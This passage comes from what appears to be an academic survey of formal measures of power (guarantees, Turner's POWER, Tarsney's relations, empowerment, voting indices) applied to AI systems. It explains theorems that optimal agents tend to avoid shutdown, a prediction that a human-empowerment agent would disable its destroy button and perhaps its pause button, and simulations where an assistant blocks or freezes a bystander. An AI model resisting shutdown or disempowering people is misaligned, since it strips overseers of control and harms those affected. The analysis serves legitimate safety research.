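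An agent with full inability can therefore still have a great deal of influence. Wang distinguishes full inability from being a dummy, an agent whose joining never changes what any coalition can guarantee. The AI system is not a dummy, because the director alone can guarantee neither result, while the director and the AI system together can guarantee both. Wang measures resistance to collusion by the size of the smallest coalition that escapes full inability. For the payment that size is two, so the arrangement resists any approver acting alone but not collusion between two.

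Wang also shows that a system with full inability over a narrow statement and a broad one has full inability over every statement in between. If a system can determine neither whether a payment goes out today nor whether it goes out this month, it also can't determine whether it goes out this week. Someone who verifies full inability at both ends of a range could therefore skip the statements in between.

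Wang proposes containing AI systems by requiring full inability, which means a system can force neither a security breach nor the absence of one. This is stricter than requiring only that it can't force a breach, since a system that can force the absence of one might use that power as leverage. But Wang warns that full inability doesn't ensure that anything good happens, because it removes the system's control without giving control to anyone else. Wang recommends combining it with powers for trusted supervisors, constraints on the environment, or outside verification. The requirement can also be too strict, since it rules out an AI monitor that can always shut down a failing machine, even though its operators may want it to have that power.

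Wang also suggests that full inability could excuse a coalition from responsibility for an outcome, which seems mistaken. An AI system might cast one of the two yes votes in a 2–1 decision to release a fraudulent payment. It had full inability before the vote, yet changing its vote would have stopped the payment. This excuse would cover both yes voters, so nobody would be individually responsible.

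### Knowing which action to take

A thief who doesn't know a safe's combination can't open the safe, even if he is physically able to enter the right numbers. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues use this example in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes* to argue that the power to achieve something requires awareness as well as opportunity. In a plain concurrent game, however, the thief has an alpha power to open the safe, because one of his available actions opens it whatever anyone else does.

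Their first attempt at a definition adds that the agent must correctly believe that it can achieve the result. They reject this with a second example. An agent stands before two doors, and knows that there is treasure behind one of them but not which. The agent correctly believes that some available action would secure the treasure, but can't tell which action that is. The order of the conditions is therefore crucial:

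- Too weak: the agent correctly believes that there is an action that ensures φ.
- Power to achieve φ: there is an action such that, if the agent chooses it, the agent correctly believes that it is ensuring φ.

Two approvers can face the same problem. Suppose the director and the AI system have two payments before them, one of which is fraudulent, and can't tell which. They can refuse either payment or both. But they don't have the power to refuse the fraudulent payment and release the genuine one, even though one combination of their votes would do that.

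Lorini and colleagues define power over others on the same basis. An agent has the power to influence another to do something if it has the power to ensure that the other will intend to do it. If a message from the AI system raised the chance of the auditor voting yes from 0.3 to 0.9, it would not give the system influencing power over her, because it wouldn't ensure that she intends to vote yes.

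Their definition gives an agent a power exactly when the agent correctly believes that it has it. This suits deliberate action but rules out unnoticed power. Abizadeh's godfather, whose henchmen serve him without his knowledge, would have no power through them. The definition also measures risk poorly when an agent can learn. An AI system that has not yet found a password counts as lacking the power to use it, but it may be able to search for it knowingly by trying thousands of passwords. Lorini and colleagues leave such cases aside because their logic covers single actions, not strategies made up of several. A security assessment would be safer if it recorded both what the system could do with full information and what it knows how to do now.

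### Building games from causal models

In a causal model, a group of agents is responsible for an outcome if it caused the outcome, while in a concurrent game, the group is responsible if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome. Kerkhove and colleagues connect the two definitions by constructing a game from a causal model.

Their example is a semi-autonomous car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The driver brakes if there is an obstacle and she is paying attention. The detector signals when there is an obstacle. The assistant keeps driving only if the driver does and the detector is silent. The car crashes if there is an obstacle and neither the driver nor the assistant brakes. In the case they study, there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted, but the detector signals and the assistant brakes, so the car doesn't crash.

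The first step in turning this into a game is to separate the variables that agents control from those that belong to the environment. An agent's moves are the possible values of its variable. Each agent moves after any agents whose variables affect its own, so the driver and the detector move first and the assistant second. Each move is an intervention that sets the agent's variable, and the equations then determine the environment's variables. The result is a tree with one starting state, four states after the first round and eight final states, one for each combination of the three agents' moves.

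The main result is that a group's choice is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that departed from its usual behaviour and would have avoided the outcome while everyone else followed the causal model. For instance, the detector's signal is a but-for cause of the car's not crashing. If the detector had stayed silent, the assistant would have kept driving, the distracted driver would not have braked, and the car would have crashed. For Halpern–Pearl causes that are not but-for causes, the equivalence holds only if certain other variables are held fixed, and one must already know which ones.

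This kind of strategy differs from an alpha power because it assumes that everyone else follows the model. If the driver and the assistant may do anything, the detector can guarantee neither a crash nor its absence. It is a dummy, since its signal affects the car only through how they respond. The driver and the assistant can each guarantee that there is no crash, by braking. Yet in the actual case, the detector mattered as much as the assistant. An account based on guarantees assigns no power to agents whose effect depends on others reacting as they normally do, such as most sensors, advisers and warning systems.

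Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that each game they construct covers only one set of background circumstances, so a car with an attentive driver needs a different game. The method also requires deterministic models without loops, so it doesn't yet cover chance or agents whose choices depend on each other.

### What guarantees leave out

A guarantee is all or nothing, so a coalition that would succeed in 99 cases out of 100 is treated the same as one that would almost never succeed. Counting the coalitions that can guarantee an outcome, or finding the size of the smallest, doesn't measure how likely an agent is to get its way. One remedy is to add probabilities to the game. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses concurrent games with chance to divide responsibility among agents in numerical shares.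 But the shares depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, so this approach relies on the counterfactual account again.

Requiring a guarantee against every possible response is a cautious way to assess the people who are supposed to keep control. If the director and the auditor can refuse a payment whatever the AI system does, their power doesn't depend on the system's good behaviour. Applying the same standard to the AI system is incautious, because it can understate the system's power. Suppose the auditor nearly always copies the system's vote. Their two votes then settle almost every payment the way the system votes, but the system's alpha powers are the same as if she distrusted it, because she could always vote otherwise. The account allows for all possible reactions equally, so it doesn't reflect that one is far more likely than the rest.

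It also takes the lists of agents and actions as given. If the company adds a fourth approver, or the AI system gains a way to cast the auditor's vote, the result is a new game with its own table of powers. Modellers can include such changes as moves in a larger game, but only if they think of them beforehand. An AI system that can write new tools for itself may add actions not on the list, and a guarantee proved for the old list may then no longer hold.

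## Is power the range of outcomes an agent can attain?

On the outcome-based account, an agent is powerful to the extent that it could achieve many different goals, given how the rest of the world is likely to behave. What an agent can guarantee, by contrast, does not depend on how other agents are likely to react.

### Averaging over goals

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of one agent acting step by step. An MDP keeps the states, actions and transition rule of the general model, but with a single agent, and adds two parts:

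- R, a reward function that assigns a number to each state.
- γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

A policy picks an action in every state. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can expect from state s onwards. If R stands for a goal, V* measures how well the agent could pursue that goal from s. Turner and colleagues average this over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

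POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

The formula adjusts the plain average in two ways. It subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't affect the reward for being there. It also multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to turn the total reward into an average per step, since a reward of 1 at every step after the present one adds up to γ/(1 − γ). Without this factor, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

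For the payment example, let the AI system's values for release and refusal be independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3. An AI system with full control always gets the outcome it prefers, so its POWER is 2/3. Without a vote it gets 1/2 on average. With one vote of three, and colleagues who are equally likely to vote yes or no, it gets its preferred outcome three times in four:

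¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × ⅓ = 7/12.

Under this distribution, POWER always equals 1/2 + |M|/6, where M is Dahl's measure calculated from what the system's vote would change. Different colleagues therefore give the same vote different amounts of power:

| AI system's position | Chance of release if it votes no | Chance of release if it votes yes | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | – | – | 1/2 |
| One vote, each colleague votes yes nine times in ten | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
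| One vote, auditor distrusts the system | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| One vote, colleagues vote at even odds | 0.25 | 0.75 | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 |
| One vote, auditor always copies it | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sole approver | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

With only two outcomes, POWER adds little to M. It is more useful with many outcomes because it combines them into a single score, which Dahl thought no valid formula could do. The distribution D makes this possible by setting how much each outcome counts relative to the others.

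### How the choice of goals affects the score

Someone has to choose D, and the choice can reverse which states rank as having more POWER. If D contains only the goal of releasing the payment, worth 1 for release and 0 for refusal, an agent stuck in the "released" state has a POWER of 1, the maximum, although it can no longer do anything. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the shutdown state, which has the most POWER if D rewards only being shut down.

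The score also depends on how finely the model divides up outcomes. Suppose the model treats nine wordings of the refusal letter as separate outcomes with independent values. A clerk who can only choose the wording then has a POWER of 9/10. An approver who alone decides whether to pay, but leaves the wording to chance, has a POWER of about 0.63. Few people would call the clerk more powerful, but to avoid this result we have to judge which differences between outcomes matter.

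Turner and colleagues published their main theorems in 2021, partly to show what still holds when nobody knows the right distribution. They take any distribution and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the options at state s include a relabelled copy of the options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ under most rearrangements. Here "most" means that s has more POWER than s′ in at least as many rearrangements as it has less. A companion theorem gives conditions under which moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal. Since many models represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, most reward functions in those models make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

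The 2021 theorems showed that in a small example with four states where the agent can remain, one of which is shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended the theory from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures that training can direct towards different goals. Turner has since said that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI alignment. The definition of POWER doesn't depend on the theorems about behaviour, and it is still useful for describing an agent's position even if real systems never act optimally.

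### When other agents have strategies

An MDP treats everyone except the agent as part of the environment. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, gives each player its own goals and a strategy, which is a rule for choosing an action given the player's goal. Player i's POWER is the reward it could expect from its best action, averaged over its possible goals, while the other players' strategies stay fixed:

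POWERᵢ = E[max over aᵢ of E(rᵢ | aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here rᵢ is player i's reward, aᵢ is its action, and σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. The outer average is over player i's goals, and the inner average is over the other players' goals and actions.

Turner first considered assuming that everyone else would act in the way that was worst for the player's goal, whatever it was. That assumption would have made POWER similar to the guarantees in the action-based account. In the payment example, the AI system's POWER would be 1/3 if both colleagues always voted against its wishes and 2/3 if they always voted for them. If the colleagues vote at even odds, it is 7/12, as before.

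The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. For example, suppose the winner of matching pennies gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both players always choose heads, the first player wins and has a POWER of 1. The second player could win by switching to tails, so she also has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2. If both toss their coins fairly, neither can expect more than 1/2 whatever strategy she switches to, so the sum is 1.

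Turner had expected the sum to be constant. When a player improves its strategy, the other players lose the chance to exploit its mistakes, but its own POWER doesn't rise because it already assumes the player's best action. Stavrianos and Turner therefore suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents with opposed goals become more capable. However, they prove this only for completely opposed goals, and the director, the auditor and the AI system usually want many of the same payments to go out.

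The definition also covers only a single round of simultaneous choices. A model can include the distrustful auditor's reaction in its transition rule, as the table above does, but only if how she reacts is fixed. Turner also set aside the power that comes from committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off her steering wheel can force the other to swerve.

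Later work applied multi-agent POWER to a human and an AI system by assuming that the AI learns far faster than the human. Its developers conceded that this assumption makes the definition uninformative about a chess match between equals. Players with pieces in the centre of the board seem to have more power because they can respond to more of their opponent's moves. But both players have only one goal, winning, so an average over many goals doesn't directly describe that advantage.

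### Comparing options without averaging

A different approach compares the sets of outcomes an agent can attain, without averaging over goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events. Each plan for moving through the tree produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent in position t can choose from a set of attainable lotteries, L(t). Tarsney defines four ways in which position t can confer more power than position u:

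- Inclusion: L(t) contains every lottery in L(u) and at least one more.
- Interiority: L(u) lies entirely inside L(t), without touching its boundary, so t extends the agent's options in every direction.
- Permuted inclusion: L(t) properly contains a copy of L(u) in which the outcomes have swapped labels.
- Permuted interiority: such a copy of L(u) lies entirely inside L(t).

He then considers agents that maximise expected utility and have randomly generated goals, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, every combination of utilities is possible, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. He also assumes that the agent is certain its goals will not change, which a system able to rewrite its goals could not take for granted. Under interiority, an agent that meets these assumptions is certain to prefer the more powerful position. Under inclusion or permuted interiority,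 it is more likely than not to choose that position, and under permuted inclusion, it is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative.

These relations cover several familiar claims about useful goals. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it, so survival keeps that lottery and adds others. Free information never removes options, because the agent can ignore it.

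But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney's theorems assume at least three outcomes, but the payment example shows the problem with two. If each colleague is equally likely to vote yes or no, the AI system can set the chance of release anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 by randomising its vote. If each colleague votes yes nine times in ten, the range is 0.81 to 0.99. Neither range contains the other, even if release and refusal swap labels, so none of the four relations ranks the two positions.

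POWER ranks the two positions, at 0.58 and 0.53, but the ranking doesn't predict which one an AI system would choose. A system whose goal is release would choose the compliant colleagues, because with them it can raise the chance of release to 0.99. A system whose goal is refusal would choose the evenly divided colleagues, because with them it can raise the chance of refusal to 0.75. If the two goals are equally likely, the system is equally likely to choose either position.

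Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can avoid this difficulty. His proof compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome more likely. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first position lets the agent eliminate any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. So the position that a random agent is more likely to prefer depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

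A single score such as POWER must therefore either reflect assumptions about goals or fail to predict which positions agents will choose. This matters less for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because it is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that power predicts behaviour better if future AI systems have a good chance of becoming dominant than if they have many rivals, in which case seeking power is risky and closes off other good options.

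### Is this power over people?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that power in this sense is not the power people worry about. An agent gains POWER whenever it becomes better placed to achieve a range of goals. It might use that position to benefit humanity, save whales or drink green tea. To conclude that such an agent will disempower people, one must also show that doing so would serve its goals and that it doesn't care enough about the harm to refrain. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

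This seems right as a point about the definition. POWER can rise without anyone losing anything, as when a company lets an AI system choose the wording of its letters. Defenders can reply that outcomes may include what happens to people. If the AI system can make the auditor lose her vote, that ability is part of its range of outcomes and is plainly power over her. But the overall score combines this ability with harmless ones, so an assessor has to look at the outcomes separately.

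They can also point out that power often involves rivalry. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any toppings by asking. Each has absolute power in his sense, without reducing anyone else's. This is possible only because everyone defers. If an AI system has near-absolute power over an outcome and won't defer, nobody else can have much power over it. Thorstad's objection is therefore weaker when an agent has a great deal of power over things that people care about than when it has only gained a few more options.

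Thorstad also disputes the inference from counting options to predicting behaviour. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. With enough states, the 2021 theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If agents would go there, designers could easily make them harmless. But if agents would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

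Dreamland is also a problem for POWER. An agent there can move freely between 99 states or stay put, so if each state is valued independently, the agent has a POWER of 0.99. A defender of POWER can lower the score by choosing a distribution that gives similar states similar values. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing what the agents in question are likely to value.

His last objection is that rearranging an agent's values shows little about how the agent will act. A person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those two values swapped. Turner's work on retargetable decision-makers comes closer to describing training, since it is about which settings of a procedure lead to power-seeking. But even if a large share of the possible settings do, that doesn't make training likely to produce one of them. Tarsney does not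 claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random. Predicting that AI systems will seek power therefore requires evidence about training, whereas measuring how much power a company has already given a system does not.

### Measuring the power of people

Heitzig and Potham apply the outcome-based account to humans and propose that an AI system should aim to increase human power. Their metric from 2025, "ICCEA power", stands for informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous power. A goal g is a set of states in which a person would count the goal as achieved. If V(s, g) is person h's chance of achieving g from state s, h's power is

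W_h(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g.

Here ζ is 2, which gives reliable options more weight than uncertain ones. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

If the only goals are to release the payment and to refuse it, a director with full control has one bit of power. If she has one of three votes and each colleague is equally likely to vote either way, she can achieve whichever goal she chooses with probability 3/4. Her power is then log₂(2 × 9/16), or about 0.17 bits. If she has no vote and the chance of release is even, her power is −1 bit.

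The metric also accounts for people's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham model a person as acting partly from habit and partly by choosing imperfectly among the available actions. If the director votes the wrong way one time in ten, her chance of achieving either goal falls from 0.75 to 0.70 and her power falls from 0.17 bits to about −0.03. An AI system can therefore raise her power by making the approval form clearer, even if her formal rights stay the same.

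The model accounts for social norms through people's habits and their beliefs about what others will do. For example, people who expect others to follow the usual rule for passing in the street can plan around it, so a robot that breaks the rule makes their goals harder to achieve. The model also assumes that people plan as if the AI system might take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, which gives the system a reason to make binding commitments.

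Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power using a formula that strongly discourages inequality. With their chosen setting, no gain to a second person who already has at least one bit of power can make up for reducing someone from one bit to none.

The idea was tested in a small gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells with one robot and one human. The human wanted to reach a cell behind a locked door but couldn't open the door. The robot didn't know this goal and got no reward for helping with it. It treated every open cell as a possible goal and learned by trial and error to increase the human's power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the metric can produce helpful behaviour without information about a person's actual goal. The test didn't involve real people,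 competing human interests or a robot with much to gain from controlling the human.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the proposal a firmer mathematical basis but reports no new experiment. It derives most of the metric's form from explicit conditions, such as the requirement that power over two independent matters adds up. It also finds that, in simple situations, an AI system following the metric would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this gives about six options.

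Such a system would also ask people to confirm their commands. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes an error one time in ten and loses 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay. The best policy is to ask for confirmation once, which by the paper's formula raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly.

An agent that aims only at human power can still resist shutdown. It is predicted to let people pause it usually, but in most cases to disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It might disable the pause button too if it considered a pause harmful enough to people.

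Heitzig and Potham admit several other possible side effects. The system might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them coordinate, or shift power between people or from one time to another. They say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when total human power increases. But the metric itself measures that increase, and they expect it to miss some important aspects of power, so they have the system favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one.

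The metric does not yet cover people's ability to affect what others can achieve, which is left for later study. If the director could remove the auditor from the list of approvers, the metric would register the auditor's loss once it happened, but it would not directly measure the power the director already has over her. The calculation also depends on the list of possible goals and the model of human behaviour, and an error in either could make the system overestimate how much it is helping. Other measures of power avoid the list of goals by measuring how strongly future states depend on an agent's actions.

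## Is power influence over states and other agents?

The influence-based account measures how strongly later events depend on an agent's choices. The oldest such measures come from the study of voting, where the event is a collective decision. Newer ones measure influence over the state of an environment, or over another agent's rewards or behaviour.

### Voting power

A voter is decisive if changing her vote alone would change the result. The Banzhaf measure, which dates from 1965, is the proportion of the other voters' possible votes that make her decisive. For voter i among n voters,

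bᵢ = (combinations of the others' votes in which i is decisive) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

In the payment example, the director and the auditor can vote in four ways between them. The AI system is decisive in the two where they disagree, so its value is 2/4 = 1/2. The rule treats all three approvers alike, so each has a value of 1/2. This value equals Dahl's difference M when the other two are each equally likely to vote yes or no.

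An approver's share of the votes is a poor guide to this kind of power. Suppose the company gave the director 49 votes, the auditor 49 and the AI system 2, and required 51 for release. Any two approvers could still release a payment and none could do so alone, so the AI system's value would still be 1/2. According to Felsenthal and Machover, Luther Martin, a delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution, pointed out in a pamphlet the year after the convention that it is a mistake to equate voting power with weight.

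The other well-known index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, counts the same decisive cases but weights them differently. Basteck and Lojkine explain each index as a voter's chance of being decisive under a different assumption about how the others vote. For the Banzhaf measure, each of the others decides by tossing a fair coin. For the Shapley–Shubik index, each votes yes independently with the same probability p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This assumption suits approvers who share a standard and so tend to all approve a plainly sound invoice. The chance that the director and the auditor disagree is then the average of 2p(1 − p), which is 1/3.

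Shapley–Shubik values always add up to 1, so each of the three approvers has 1/3 whether release takes one, two or three yes votes. The Banzhaf values for those thresholds are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover say "voting power" can mean either I-power, a voter's potential influence over the outcome, or P-power, her expected share of a fixed prize. Values that add up to 1 are a natural way to divide a prize, but approvers who check invoices aren't dividing anything, so I-power is the relevant notion for them.

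### May power depend on preferences?

Neither index depends on what the voters want. Felsenthal and Machover call the result a priori power, since it comes from the decision rule alone. They contrast it with actual power, which also depends on diplomacy, political pressure and voters' particular interests. They considered actual power too complicated to analyse in practice.

Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén proposed measuring an agent's actual power by how much the outcome changes when the agent's preferences change slightly. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, rejected this measure because they argued that power depends only on the rules of the game. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that preferences help to determine potential outcomes as well as actual ones. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg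 (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, also defended the use of preferences, with an index that combines them with rules and the players' strategic calculations.

Basteck and Lojkine reply that their own method, which varies only the agent's preferences, still measures an ability. The agent's menu, as they call it, is the set of outcomes that result from varying those preferences. If the director and the auditor disagree, the AI system's menu is {released, refused}. If they agree, it contains one outcome. If both decide by tossing coins, the menu has 1.5 outcomes on average, and subtracting 1 gives the Banzhaf value. A priori power is therefore an average of actual power over possible colleagues.

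This answers much of Braham and Holler's objection, but a company must still make a practical choice about whose votes to assume. If it is writing rules that will outlast its present staff, it has reason to average over many possible approvers. It should use the present approvers' voting records if it wants to find out how much this month's payments depend on the AI system.

The reply still requires a list of preferences that the agent might have had. Basteck and Lojkine criticise an index by Görlach and Motz that takes this list from the other players' preferences, because a sole approver would then have no alternative preferences to test. Their own framework covers only procedures in which nobody gains by misreporting preferences, which is true of a yes-or-no vote but not of many votes among three or more options.

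### Empowerment

Empowerment extends the idea of influence from decisions to states of any kind. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, give the definition as

𝓔(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A_T; S_T | s).

Here A_T is a sequence of T actions, and S_T is the state after T steps. I is mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about the later state an observer loses, on average, by learning the actions. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. In information theory, this makes empowerment the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states.

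Suppose the AI system has one vote of three and its colleagues vote at even odds. The best it can do here is to vote yes half the time. An observer who doesn't know its vote then regards release and refusal as equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the observer learns the vote, one result has a chance of 3/4 and the other 1/4, which leaves

−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits.

The system's empowerment is the difference, about 0.19 bits. A sole approver's vote removes all the uncertainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Other colleagues give other values:

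| AI system's position | Chance of release if it votes no | Chance of release if it votes yes | M | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each colleague votes yes nine times in ten | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Auditor distrusts the system | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Colleagues vote at even odds | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Auditor always copies it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sole approver | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

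Empowerment and M rank these positions in the same order, but they can rank others differently. A vote that raises the chance of release from 0.40 to 0.60 has an M of 0.20, slightly more than the vote in the first row, but only 0.03 bits of empowerment. The first-row vote has more empowerment because, with compliant colleagues, a yes from the system makes release nearly certain. If the system voted each way equally often, about 95 in 100 refusals would follow a no, so a refusal is strong evidence of how it voted.

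Because the definition lets the agent choose its actions freely, it doesn't count matching other people's decisions as power. An AI system that predicts its colleagues' votes and votes the same way has an empowerment of 0 if those colleagues always agree with one another.

Like POWER, though, empowerment depends on how finely a model describes the states. If the model counts each wording as a separate state, the clerk with nine wordings of a refusal letter would have log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits of empowerment, more than three times the score of a sole approver.

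A practical advantage of empowerment is that it doesn't require writing down the agent's goals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes it for evaluating AI agents, as a method that would scale better than costly, hand-made benchmarks. Other researchers have trained AI assistants to increase a person's empowerment, so that they can help without guessing what the person wants.

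### Empowering one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues tested how an assistant that increases one person's empowerment affects other people. In simulated grids, the assistant learned to increase the empowerment of a simulated user while a simulated bystander moved around the same grid. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a starred square, though in two of the grids they had to touch a key first. Both could stand on the square at once, so they weren't competing. The assistant didn't know either person's goal.

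The assistant had different abilities in each of four grids. It could push and pull neighbouring boxes in the first, only push them in the second, and move any box from a distance in the third. In the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant with an estimate of empowerment and with three simpler measures of how many different states the user could reach, or how varied those states were. The bystander lost empowerment in every grid under every objective.

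In the first grid, the assistant pushed a box to where it blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway, and never pulled it back. Moving aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. In the fourth grid, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box across. The experiment shows that one person can lose influence without malice or conflicting goals if the assistant controls a bottleneck that both people need. It doesn't show how often assistants would reduce a bystander's empowerment elsewhere, because the researchers designed the grid by hand, with a narrow hallway and a user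 who began trapped in a corner.

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the same 106 layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest, which was better than the researchers had expected. However, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that considered only her.

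A sum doesn't protect both people in every case, as the payment example shows. Suppose the AI system sees the auditor's vote before casting its own, and the director and the auditor each vote yes half the time. The system's choice of voting rule then determines how much empowerment each of them has:

| AI system's voting rule | Director's bits | Auditor's bits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at random | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
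| Always vote yes | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Always vote against the auditor | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the last rule, the auditor's and the system's votes always cancel out, so the director decides every payment. An assistant that maximised the sum would choose this rule and leave the auditor with no influence, even though always voting yes would give both people more influence than a random vote. A formula that penalises inequality, like the one Heitzig and Potham use for their own metric, would lower this rule's score.

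### Power to lower another agent's reward

Influence on states doesn't reveal who gains or loses. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure one agent's power over another by how far it could reduce the other's reward. Their "1-step adversarial power" of agent j over agent i is a difference between two quantities:

- the total reward i can expect if everyone acts as usual;
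- the total reward i can expect if j takes the action that is worst for i, once, and everyone then acts as usual again.

They illustrate a surprising consequence with a game in which two players each choose X, Y or Z. Player 2's rewards are as follows:

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y | Player 2 chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses X | −10 | −9 | −8 |
| Player 1 chooses Y | −10 | −9 | −8 |
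| Player 1 chooses Z | −10 | −9 | −8 |

Player 2 does badly whatever happens, but player 1 has no power over her, because all of player 1's actions are equally bad for her. Li and Dennis reason that a harm which follows from every available action is inevitable. They compare player 1's actions only with one another, not with a game without player 1. Suppose a company installs an AI system that delays every payment by a week, whichever action it takes. The suppliers lose money, but the system has no power over the delay, while the company does because it could have chosen not to install the system.

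The definition also gives an agent no power over another if it is already doing its worst to them, which is more troubling for anyone assessing an AI system. Suppose the auditor gets a reward of 1 if a particular genuine payment goes out and 0 if it doesn't. She votes yes, and the director votes yes or no at even odds. If the AI system normally votes yes, the payment is certain to go out. Switching to no would cut the chance to 1/2, so the system's power over the auditor is 1/2. If the system normally votes no, the chance is already 1/2 and the system can't lower it, so its power over her is 0.

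The measure also leaves out the ability to help, and it can miss harm that takes several steps, such as switching off an alarm to send money out later. Li and Dennis wanted a quantity that would help cooperating agents avoid depending too heavily on any one partner, and for this purpose the partner's usual good behaviour is a sensible starting point. They don't present the measure as the correct definition of power.

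Agents can be trained to maximise task reward minus a penalty of λ times the power that others have over them. In one small game, a risky action earns 3 but lets the partner reduce this to 0, while a safe action earns 2 whatever the partner does. The risky action therefore scores 3 − 3λ, and an agent prefers the safe one when λ is above 1/3. In simulations modelled on a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with this penalty gave one another less power than agents trained on task reward alone.

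### Influence through advice

An AI system might influence people just by talking to them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies such a system, which researchers call an oracle. In the paper's model, a person's reliance on the advice can grow as she uses it, although people have often regarded oracles as safe because anyone can ignore advice. For example, a driver might gradually stop checking the directions and after a year be unable to work out the route alone.

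At each step, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ),

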